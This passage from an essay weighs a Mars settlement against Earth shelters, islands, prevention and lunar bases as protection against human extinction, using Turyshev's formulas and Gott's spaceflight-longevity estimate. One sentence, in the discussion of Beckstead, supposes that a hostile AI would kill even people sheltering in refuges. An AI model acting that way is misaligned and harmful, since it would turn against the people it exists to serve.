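A better rocket brings the readiness date forward only if the lack of one is delaying the settlement. Turyshev treats the project as several chains of tasks in which each task has to wait for the one before it. The chains can run side by side, so the earliest possible readiness date is when the longest chain ends. If one chain takes 20 years and another takes 60, halving the first doesn't change the readiness date.

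One long chain is the growth of industry. Turyshev's rule for how long growth takes is:

time needed = ln(final capacity ÷ starting capacity) ÷ yearly growth rate

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is what remains after replacing worn-out equipment. A tenfold increase takes 46 years at 5% a year and 23 years at 10%. Growing from a town of 1,000 to Musk's city of a million would take three tenfold increases, or 138 years at 5% and 69 at 10%. Doing it in 30 years would require growth of 23% a year, or a doubling every three years. Since about 5% of the equipment in Turyshev's town wears out annually, factories and ships would together have to supply new equipment equal to about 28% of the existing stock every year.

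Shipping complete factories from Earth would shorten these times, as Turyshev notes, and a refuge might not need a million people. But his rule implies that a successful demonstration could come decades before the settlement is ready. Settlers who had built one working pilot plant for each essential product, and had to enlarge them all a hundredfold at 10% a year, would need another 46 years. If the first crew landed in 15 years and had those plants running immediately, the settlement would be ready in about 61 years. If the danger were spread evenly over the century, the settlement would then reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.35 percentage points.

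Human reproduction is also slow, and more money would hardly speed it up. Turyshev calls a first expedition to Mars within 10 to 20 years an optimistic possibility. Suppose a crew lands in 10 years, someone has a baby there 5 years later, and that child has a healthy baby at 25. The second birth would come 40 years from now, in only one family.

The timing formula depends on when a settlement can sustain itself, which might be before anyone has proved that it can. If Martian gravity turned out to be harmless, a young population with working factories would count as a refuge even before the proof. But families would be reluctant to move there, and investors to build for them, until they knew the gravity was safe. Experimenters can shorten the wait by starting early. They can raise several generations of mammals in an orbiting centrifuge before anyone lands on Mars, and Turyshev recommends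 running such trials at the same time as tests of closed habitats and of robotic mining and manufacturing.

### Gott's argument that the ships may stop

Even if no catastrophe occurs, supply ships could stop coming before a settlement becomes self-sufficient. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, tries to estimate how likely that is from the age of human spaceflight alone.

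He starts from the assumption behind his estimate of humanity's future, that nobody should expect to be observing from a special position, which he calls the Copernican principle. Suppose someone comes across a thing at a random point in its lifetime. There is a 95% chance that they are seeing it during the middle 95% of that lifetime, after the first fortieth and before the last. If they are right at the start of that middle stretch, one-fortieth of the lifetime has passed and 39 fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. If they are right at the end of it, the future is one thirty-ninth of the past. So, with 95% confidence:

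past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39

When Gott published the method in *Nature* in May 1993, people had been flying in space for 32 years. By his formula, human spaceflight would last between 10 months and 1,248 more years. He later told the American broadcaster PBS that this left only a "brief window of opportunity" for settling another planet. When he wrote the 2007 paper, human spaceflight was 45 years old. The same reasoning gives an even chance that anything will last at least as long as it already has, so he urged people to establish a self-supporting colony on Mars within the next 45 years, by about 2051.

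Human spaceflight is now 65 years old, which gives a 95% range of 20 months to 2,535 years for how much longer it will last. The chance that it lasts at least another t years is 65 ÷ (65 + t).

| Years for which the settlement needs ships | Chance that human spaceflight lasts that long |
|---|---|
| 20 | 76% |
| 30 | 68% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 39% |

If these figures are right, the benefit of a settlement is considerably smaller. In Turyshev's example, a 68% chance that the ships keep flying for 30 years would reduce the benefit from 0.63 points to about 0.43.

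Gott himself worried that funding would not last. He pointed out that the Egyptians stopped building great pyramids and that China ended Admiral Zheng He's voyages, which had reached Africa. In the PBS interview, he recalled people saying in the 1960s that the Moon would be easier to reach in the 1990s. It was harder, because governments were willing to spend less. He added that a self-supporting colony would avoid this problem, since the colonists would vote to keep it going. Loss of government support soon affected his own 2007 plan, which relied on the Ares V, a heavy rocket that NASA was designing at the time. The US government cancelled the programme in 2010.

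Gott's plan was far too small to create a self-sufficient settlement. He wanted to send eight people, with frozen eggs and sperm for genetic variety and 50 tons of equipment each. Including the ships to carry them and emergency return vehicles, he needed 501 tons on the surface. He calculated that NASA had launched enough into orbit in the previous 45 years to put 2,146 tons on Mars. But eight people could not operate the farms, workshops and clinics such a settlement needs, and even Salotti's optimistic minimum was 110. At four children per couple, Gott's colony would take 300 years to reach 8,000 people, and it would depend on Earth for most of that time, long after the 45 years were over.

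### How far to trust the formula

Gott's formula correctly predicted the closing dates of all 40 plays and musicals that had closed by 2007, out of 44 open on and off Broadway the day his *Nature* paper appeared. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, the formula had been right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case still open. That success rate is very close to 95%, but the upper end of the predicted range is 1,521 times the lower end, so a prediction can be correct without helping anyone to plan. The tests also cover large groups, and a method can be right about a group as a whole while giving poor odds for one member that people know more about.

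The physicist Carlton Caves proposed testing the formula on dogs, and found 24 belonging to members of his department. Gott expected his range to hold for at least 22 of them. But the same reasoning gives every dog an even chance of doubling its age, which is implausible for a 14-year-old dog. Gott replies that the formula applies to a dog picked at random, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. He also refuses to use it at weddings, because the guests are there specifically to see a marriage begin. So the formula works best when people know only a thing's age.

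Caves and another critic, Buch, also raised a deeper objection. People are more likely to come across something that lasts a long time, so coming across it at all is evidence that it will last. This cancels the evidence, from finding it young, that it will end soon. On their view, its age shows only that it has lasted at least that long. Gott replies that the cancellation works when people already know how long such things usually last, as they do for American presidents, but fails when they have no idea. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland support him with the example of an astronaut who lands among unfamiliar geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. It seems sensible to expect a geyser that has been erupting for ten minutes to stop before one that has been erupting for ten years.

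Human spaceflight falls between the geysers and the presidents. There are no records of other species' space programmes to compare it with, but people know who pays for this one and why. SpaceX earns money from satellites, and the United States and China are competing to put people on the Moon, so there is demand for rockets apart from Mars. The formula's result also depends on which programme one considers. Starship first flew in April 2023, and applying the formula to Starship alone would give an even chance that it stops flying within four years.

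The end of one programme also need not be final. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972, and NASA now plans to land astronauts there again in 2028. After Zheng He's voyages ended, European sailors crossed the oceans within the same century. If the ships stopped before the settlement was ready, its people would probably die or go home, but a later generation could start again. That would be a long delay for the species, and the timing formula applies to it as it does to any other delay.

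The war that Musk fears would stop the ships is probably a small part of the risk that the flights end. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance, and the experts 8%, to a nuclear catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly, that comes to between 1.5% and 3% over 30 years. Smaller wars could end the flights too, but Gott's formula gives a 32% chance that they end within 30 years for any reason. That figure is too rough to use as an estimate, but it suggests that boredom and budget cuts may be more likely than a world war to end the flights.

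### Whether a late settlement is still worth having

Advocates can reply that a settlement built too late for this century's dangers would still protect people from those of the next. If the danger stays at 1% a century for three centuries, a settlement that takes 100 years instead of 30 still keeps about three-quarters of its benefit, 1.8 percentage points out of 2.4. The timing objection defeats the case only if most of the danger falls in the next few decades, and no one has shown that it does.

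This reply also weakens the claim that people must hurry. If the danger is steady at 1% a century, each ten years of delay reduces the settlement's benefit by only 0.09 percentage points. People could use those years to make Earth safer, or wait until Martian industry becomes cheaper to build. The case for starting now then depends mostly on the chance that the ships will stop.

Gott's formula can illustrate how much a delay matters. Suppose the danger lasts three centuries and the settlement needs 30 years of flights. Starting today would give a benefit of about 1.65 points, after allowing for the 32% chance that flights end too soon. Starting in 20 years would give about 1.3 points. If flights were certain to continue, the same delay would reduce the benefit only from 2.4 points to 2.2. Someone who doubts Gott's reasoning therefore has less reason to rush.

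The reply works less well for people who think the danger is very high. At Thorstad's pessimistic figure of 20% a century, if a settlement took a century to build, there would be a one in five chance that everyone on Earth died before it was ready. People who are most worried about the next hundred years would need some other protection in the meantime.

A late settlement also has to remain independent for centuries, and it could lose that independence. Ships from Earth would keep bringing cheaper medicines and machines, and the city might close its own factories to save money. If it could live without Earth for only half of the dangerous period, it would provide about half of the benefit.

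Musk's pay incentives from SpaceX don't require the settlement to be independent of Earth either. According to Fortune, the company's board has granted him a billion extra shares, potentially worth $600 billion or more, which he receives only if SpaceX's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony on Mars has at least a million inhabitants. A city of a million that still bought its computer chips and medicines from Earth would meet the population condition.

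## Comparing Mars with refuges and prevention on Earth

One objection to premise 5, that a settlement would do more for its cost than the alternatives, is that Earth would still have breathable air, running water, living soil and full gravity after a nuclear war or a pandemic. Mars has a thin carbon dioxide atmosphere, ice, harmful dust and 38% of Earth's gravity. One reader of Sandberg's essay for the Oxford Uehiro Centre commented that after any disaster people could name, Earth would "seem like paradise compared to Mars".

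The objection is also that a refuge on Earth would cost less. The machinery that keeps a town alive on Mars would also keep one alive in a disused mine, and engineers could deliver it by road. At each launch window, Turyshev's town of 1,000 people would import 39 shiploads of replacement equipment, which would fill about 160 lorries.

These points about living conditions and cost are right, but they don't show that a shelter on Earth would protect people from the disaster as well as Mars would. p covers only disasters that kill everyone on Earth, including submarine crews, the staff of polar stations and anyone who reached a bunker. A new refuge on Earth would therefore help the species only if it could survive a disaster that killed the people in every existing refuge.

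### Barriers against dangers nobody has foreseen

Most protective measures work against one threat; a vaccine stockpile, for example, would not help in a nuclear winter. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) used a method from engineering to look for protection that would also work against disasters nobody has thought of.

Jebari regards humanity's numbers, and its spread over most of the planet's land, as a safety margin like those used in engineering. Engineers who calculate that a bridge can carry 100 tonnes may limit the load to 50, or even 10, in case they overlooked something. They also place several barriers in a row. Each should be able to stop a failure by itself, and they should be different enough that no single cause can breach them all. Medieval fortresses, for example, had a moat, high walls, boiling oil and sometimes a secret way out.

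A refuge would give humanity a way to survive if prevention failed. This is the best reason to spend some money on refuges even where prevention is good, and advocates of a Mars settlement can make the same argument. Jebari thinks underground refuges could provide similar benefits at a fraction of the cost and risk.

He proposes remote underground shelters that always have people inside, because a shelter that fills up only after the alarm may let in someone who is already infected. Each would hold about 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40, with frozen embryos for genetic variety. Governments would draft residents at random, the way American courts select jurors, and replace them every year or so with people who had spent a few weeks in quarantine. Indoor farms and a small nuclear reactor would let residents stay for decades.

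Jebari estimates the cost of a shelter by comparing it with an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a shelter would cost $20 billion. He compares this with an estimate of $35 billion, plus $7.35 billion a year, for a four-person Moon base. Scaled up to 80 colonists, his minimum for restarting the species, that becomes $700 billion, plus about $150 billion a year. The scaling is crude and the estimate predates Starship. But even if cheaper rockets cut the $700 billion by 97%, the colony would cost about as much as the shelter, not counting the industry it would need to become self-sufficient.

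Nick D and Rob S (2019) took opposite sides in *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, written for a contest on the blog Slate Star Codex. They started from Musk's estimate that a self-sustaining city of a million would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion. Scaled in proportion to population, a settlement of 16,000 would cost $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. They estimated that a building for the same number on Earth would cost about $1 billion, excluding its farms and power plant. The low end of the Mars range looks competitive only because they scaled it in proportion, and industries such as chipmaking can't be shrunk to fit a town of 16,000.

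The writer who had argued for space conceded that people should build shelters on Earth first.

### Which disasters a shelter would help with

Beckstead (2015), a sceptic of shelters, argues in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that a refuge matters only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then aid recovery in a way that nobody outside could.

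Few disasters meet all three conditions. Some, such as a hostile AI, would probably kill the people in the refuge too. Many others would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere, because the world already has accidental refuges. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population, with food for about four and a half months. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, and their crews of more than 100 can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 peoples live largely without outside contact and feed themselves without modern industry.

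Beckstead found only two proposed disasters in which people in a refuge might be the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction. One is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. The other is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon whose casing would turn into long-lived radioactive dust. No country is known to have built one, and an early analysis cast doubt on whether the dust would spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

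Beckstead replies to Jebari that unforeseen disasters will probably resemble the known ones, so they will usually be too severe or too mild for a refuge to matter. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on disasters people have already imagined, and Jebari was worried about the ones they haven't. Beckstead's conditions also apply to a Mars settlement, which humanity would need only if nobody on Earth survived.

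Refuges are more promising against famine. Beckstead points out that a refuge would add almost nothing to the world's food, but a hidden one could keep hungry outsiders from taking its food. At the rate Turyshev uses for his town, 150 people would eat about 340 tonnes of dry food in ten years, which is longer than the worst part of a nuclear winter lasts in most models. That much wheat costs less than $100,000 at recent prices. A shelter could therefore protect people from nuclear winter about as well as Mars could, and governments could have several ready within a few years.

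### Keeping disease out of a shelter

Disease is harder to keep out. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) set a standard they call surface independence, meaning complete isolation from Earth's surface, which a refuge could achieve underground, underwater or in space. Its residents would have to make their own food, and the paper suggests chemical synthesis, which uses less energy than growing crops under lamps but may make less pleasant meals. An underground refuge would also overheat unless its builders ran pipes through the rock or put it near flowing groundwater or in ice.

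Even a perfectly sealed shelter can let in a disease when its crew changes. The formula for infected ships reaching Mars applies here under the same assumptions. If a whole new crew enters every T months after Q months of quarantine, and doctors discover the disease D months after its release, the chance that infected people are already inside by then is (D − Q)/T. Under Jebari's plan, crews change yearly after a short quarantine, assumed here to be one month. A stricter plan would have three-year tours and six months of quarantine.

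| Months before anyone notices the disease | Jebari's shelter | Shelter with stricter rules | Mars, with six months' isolation after the voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 92% | 17% | 0% |
| 24 | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 36 | 100% | 83% | 92% |

Jebari's crews would be far more exposed than Martians, but the stricter rules would make them nearly as safe. Six such shelters could offer better protection if one of them changed its crew every six months. If doctors found the disease within three years, at least one shelter would always be free of it. Even at $20 billion each, the six would cost $120 billion.

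The formula covers only infected people entering. A germ could also get in with deliveries or through a faulty seal, and attackers who knew the timetable could plan around it.

More recent proposals aim to protect many people cheaply. In 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who by then directed biosecurity grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued for stockpiling reusable masks and turning rooms in ordinary homes into simple shelters. A fan pushes filtered air into the room and keeps the pressure slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through the cracks instead of in. High-efficiency filters stop at least 99.97% of the particles that are hardest to catch, and a second filter would remove nearly all of the rest. Such rooms could keep millions of people alive through the first months of an outbreak. They would still need clean food and water, and a germ that persisted in the soil would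 still be there when they came out.

### Islands and other places where people already live

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018), Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green write that islands could protect people against many disasters, especially disease, but warn of tsunamis and of infections that birds carry. Islands are also cheap refuges, since many remote ones already have a research station, a harbour and stores. Among the other options, they rate converted nuclear submarines as one of the most cost-effective.

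The Covid pandemic was the largest test of refuges on Earth. Seth Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia, both of which largely kept the virus out for two years. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), they concluded that a refuge need not be remote or exotic. China, for example, shares land borders with 14 countries and has more than a billion people. But the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* notes that before the study had finished peer review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia had decided to open its borders. A country can be a refuge for as long as its government can keep people apart and its citizens accept the restrictions. They would presumably accept them for longer if the disease killed most of the people it infected.

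In Resilience's *The Mars obsession* (2022), the writer Kurt Cobb imagines, as a thought experiment, dividing Earth into 20 to 25 regions that never trade or exchange visitors, probably on pain of death. The Black Death never reached the Americas because nobody was yet sailing there from Europe, and smallpox arrived once Europeans began to. Few people would accept the loss of freedom in Cobb's scheme. A milder version is plausible, in which a place such as New Zealand trades normally but keeps enough fuel, seed, fertiliser and spare parts to manage alone for several years.

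### Food without sunlight, arms control and disease prevention

Refuges save a few people so that the species can go on. Other measures would save most of the people alive as well.

David Denkenberger, one of Baum's co-authors, founded ALLFED to find ways of feeding people through disasters such as a nuclear winter. Possible foods include seaweed that can grow in dim, cool conditions, sugar made from wood and straw, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Companies already sell this protein as animal feed. All of these foods depend on factories and ports that still work, and nobody has tried to expand production nearly as fast as would be necessary. Beckstead thought that testing such plans would probably do more good than building refuges.

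Arms control has helped shrink the world's nuclear arsenals by more than 80% since the 1980s. Under a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar began in 1991, the United States paid to deactivate more than 7,000 former Soviet warheads, on a budget of a few hundred million dollars a year. If the remaining arsenals became too small for any war to cause a deep nuclear winter, humanity would no longer face that risk of extinction.

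Governments have spent much less on preventing biological attacks. In *The Precipice*, Ord noted that the international body supporting the ban on biological weapons had a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than that of a typical McDonald's restaurant. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that, in a world with highly capable AI, stronger safeguards would cut the yearly risk of a major man-made epidemic by nearly three-quarters. These safeguards might work less well against a skilled group that wanted to kill everyone, but the estimate makes an e of 0.5 look attainable.

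Prevention also starts to work within years, whereas a settlement might take decades. But prevention depends on lasting cooperation, as the end of New START showed, and a refuge doesn't.

### What Mars would add

Sandberg argues that isolation would protect a Mars settlement. A spacecraft is a natural quarantine, weapons would have to cross space, and the radio delay would hinder some kinds of harmful information. Strict rules could reproduce much of the quarantine on Earth, but people break rules. Jebari worries that desperate outsiders would force their way into a shelter, and that residents would open the door to look for their families. Distance would make both much harder on Mars. For a shelter on Earth, Jebari suggests keeping the location secret and either requiring a majority vote to leave or using an automatic lock triggered by something like a stock-market crash.

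Mars's advantage would be greatest against something like mirror bacteria, which could persist in soil and water. People in a shelter on Earth would then have to stay sealed in permanently, so they would need the same kinds of factories and farms as a Martian town, built underground. Earth would still provide full gravity and shielding, but much of the saving from building there instead of on Mars would be gone.

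Advocates also prefer a working society to a small staffed refuge. A hundred and fifty draftees on one-year terms would have to restart farming, medicine and industry with whatever tools they had. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, thinks that a group of about 100 might have to begin with hunting and gathering, and suggests filling refuges with people who already live that way. A self-sufficient city on Mars would have hospitals, schools and factories in daily use, but New Zealand already has these and a population of five million.

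The strongest point in favour of Mars may be that people would be less likely to give up on a settlement there during quiet times. A government that builds a bunker has to pay for it every year while nothing happens. The bunker for the US Congress under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia closed after a journalist exposed it. Nick D and Rob S noted that a shelter on Earth would be easy to abandon, while bringing thousands of settlers home from Mars would cost billions of dollars over several years. People on Mars would also have jobs and homes to keep up. But until the settlement can survive without Earth, a government could abandon it by cancelling the flights. An Earth refuge could also have everyday uses, and Nick D and Rob S suggested running theirs as a subsidised town for technology companies.

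Sandberg answered the reader who called Earth a paradise by saying that people might develop sealed, self-sufficient habitats more readily for space, and could then use them on Earth. Enthusiasm for Mars could attract money for research that nobody would fund for a bunker. But the habitats still have to work on Earth first. In Biosphere 2, for example, trees unexpectedly grew too weak to hold themselves up because there was no wind to strengthen them. Sandberg's argument is therefore a good reason to fund long trials of closed habitats, but a weaker reason to send people to live in them on Mars.

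### Turyshev's comparison rule

Turyshev gives a rule for weighing a settlement against an alternative. Both must aim at the same outcome, over the same period and with the same accounting of costs. In words, the settlement is the better choice only if:

value at stake × p × (q − e) + difference in other benefits > difference in cost

The value at stake is how much people think avoiding everyone's death is worth, in the same units as the cost. The difference q − e is the settlement's advantage over the alternative, which can either prevent the catastrophe or keep somebody alive on Earth.

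His example uses illustrative numbers, not estimates. It assumes that other benefits are equal, e is 0.5 and the settlement costs more than the alternative by one thousandth of the value at stake. If q is 0.9, then p must exceed 0.001 ÷ (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.25%. If q is 0.6, the margin over the alternative falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and p must exceed 1%. If q is no greater than e, a settlement that costs more can't be justified on these grounds at any value of p.

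If the settlement costs $1 trillion more than the alternative, and that is one thousandth of the value at stake, then the value at stake is $1,000 trillion, about eight years of the world's economic output. Someone who thinks human survival is worth ten times as much needs a p of only 0.025% in the first case. But if q is below e, valuing survival more highly strengthens the case for the alternative.

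These thresholds assume that the settlement already exists. Turyshev says that if the programme is still under construction, the comparison has to track both options over time. Suppose again that the danger is spread evenly over 100 years, and that the alternative works from the start.

| Settlement | Share of catastrophes in which it preserves the species | Same share for the alternative | p must exceed |
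|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now, q = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25% |
| Ready now, q = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Ready after 30 years, q = 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77% |
| Ready after 30 years, q = 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.50 | No value is enough |
| Ready after 50 years, q = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | No value is enough |

If q is 0.9, the settlement has to be ready within about 44 years to beat an alternative that immediately halves the danger. The low value of p, 0.1%, fails in every row, and the middle value, 1%, narrowly passes in the third.

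"Other benefits" also matter a great deal when comparing Mars with prevention. Cutting a 1% chance of extinction to 0.5% would save about 40 million lives on average, counting only people alive now. A settlement or a bunker would save almost none of them. Mars would bring scientific discoveries and perhaps some business, but these seem unlikely to outweigh 40 million lives.

The rule describes a choice between two options, but people could choose both. If prevention had already halved the danger, a finished settlement with a q of 0.9 would still preserve the species in 45% of the catastrophes that would have happened without prevention. That figure is probably too high, because the disasters that good prevention failed to stop would more often be deliberate attacks, which a Mars settlement is less likely to survive.

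The comparison therefore depends on which disasters make up p. A hidden store of grain could protect against nuclear winter as well as a Mars settlement could, and determined attackers might reach both Mars and the shelters. Mars is clearly better mainly against an accidental release of something that spreads through the environment and never goes away. Even that advantage would shrink if residents of shelters already inside the 44-year limit could stay sealed in permanently.

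### The Moon as a nearer refuge

Sandberg thinks a settlement on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages as one on Mars, and Musk now plans to build on the Moon first. In 2018, however, Musk told an audience in Texas that he wanted a self-sustaining base on Mars "because it's more likely to survive than a moon base", according to the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk wants to colonize Mars to prepare for World War III*.

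The Moon's closeness makes it a weaker refuge than Mars. An enemy could launch a warhead at the Moon without waiting for a launch window, and it would arrive in a few days. Visitors could also arrive every day, and a lunar city would have to quarantine each of them for six months to match the voyage to Mars. Even then, a disease that stayed hidden for a year would almost certainly get in, compared with a 23% chance for Mars. The city could close its port for two years at a time, but it would be unlikely to do so if it depended on trade and tourism.

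The Moon is also a poorer place for a settlement to become independent. Turyshev notes that Mars has carbon dioxide, nitrogen and water-bearing minerals, while usable water on the Moon depends on the site. Lunar nights last two weeks, and gravity is one-sixth of Earth's, which makes pregnancy and childhood even more uncertain there than on Mars. But messages between the Moon and Earth take just over a second, and rescue is possible. Turyshev thinks supplied lunar outposts are plausible within 10 to 20 years, but expects broad local industry to take several decades.

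A lunar city could make up for some of this by being ready sooner. In Turyshev's example, a lunar city ready after 20 years would match a Martian one ready after 30 if the lunar city's q were about 0.79 instead of 0.9. But a lunar city that had to import nitrogen from Earth to replace what leaked away would never become ready.

### Archives beyond Earth

An archive is far cheaper than a city. Musk, who proposed one in December 2026, suggested engraving the text with lasers on stone or another durable material so that people could read it thousands of years later without electricity. Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) reports that the plan has no launch date, budget or mission.

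In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022) had already worked out a more detailed version, with a data store on the Moon updated from Earth by laser. It would hold 30 million books, 84.5 million journal articles, half a million films, recent satellite pictures and the genomes of known species. Their figures add up to about 10.7 million gigabytes, which would fit on about 600 of the tape cartridges companies use for backups. Sending the books and articles would take about three weeks at the speed NASA has already reached with a laser link to the Moon.

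The collection is small enough that people could also put copies in hundreds of places on Earth. Ezell and his co-authors reply that remote places may not be safe, survivors may not know where to look, and digital storage wears out. Settlers on the Moon could maintain the equipment and would know that it was there. But the plan would then require settlers, and Ezell and his co-authors accept that recovery would depend on whether the settlement was self-sufficient. The Memory of Mankind project is already storing records in a salt mine, on ceramic tablets that should last far longer than digital copies.

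Musk's example is the fall of Rome, after which western Europe couldn't build on the same scale for centuries. The knowledge survived in Constantinople, where builders finished the great domed church of Hagia Sophia in 537, about sixty years after the last western emperor lost his throne. The west lacked money, trained workers and a state that could organise them, none of which an archive can supply.

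### Whether Mars takes money or attention from Earth

Cobb calls the idea of a second planet misdirection. He thinks people with financial and political interests use it to distract from the damage they do on Earth. Another commenter on Sandberg's essay feared that if people came to believe nobody can reduce the risks on Earth, they would compete for places in the lifeboat and make the risks worse.

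Sandberg argues that a Mars settlement need not take money from prevention, because space spending comes from a different "account" than spending to reduce risk. This is largely true of SpaceX's own money, since its investors and satellite customers would not otherwise be paying for disease surveillance. A settlement paid for by governments could compete with prevention for money, but the cheapest forms of prevention cost so little that the size of government budgets can't be what is holding them back. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024. One per cent of a $100 billion Mars programme would be about 700 times the yearly budget that Ord cites for supporting the ban on biological weapons.

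But large projects can compete for the same money. Instead of spending $100 billion on a Mars settlement, a government could build several sealed shelters or pay for filtered air in a great many public buildings. Engineers who can design closed habitats are also scarce, and a Mars program could draw them away from work on shelters or train more of them.

The fear that a backup would make leaders careless has a precedent in the Cold War, when critics of shelter programmes said that governments expecting to survive a nuclear war would be readier to risk one. In the early 1980s Thomas K. Jones, an official in Reagan's Defense Department, told the journalist Robert Scheer that with enough shovels to dig shelters, everybody would make it. A bunker is more dangerous in this way than a Mars settlement, because it could protect the leader who starts the war, who would still be on Earth when the missiles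 arrived.

Public attention is harder to measure, and neither Cobb nor the commenter offers evidence that talk of Mars has weakened support for protecting Earth. Washington and Moscow let New START lapse because of disputes with each other, not because of Mars. The worry would be more serious if politicians cited a settlement as a reason to spend less on prevention. Turyshev rejects that reasoning: "Building that option is not a substitute for protecting Earth."
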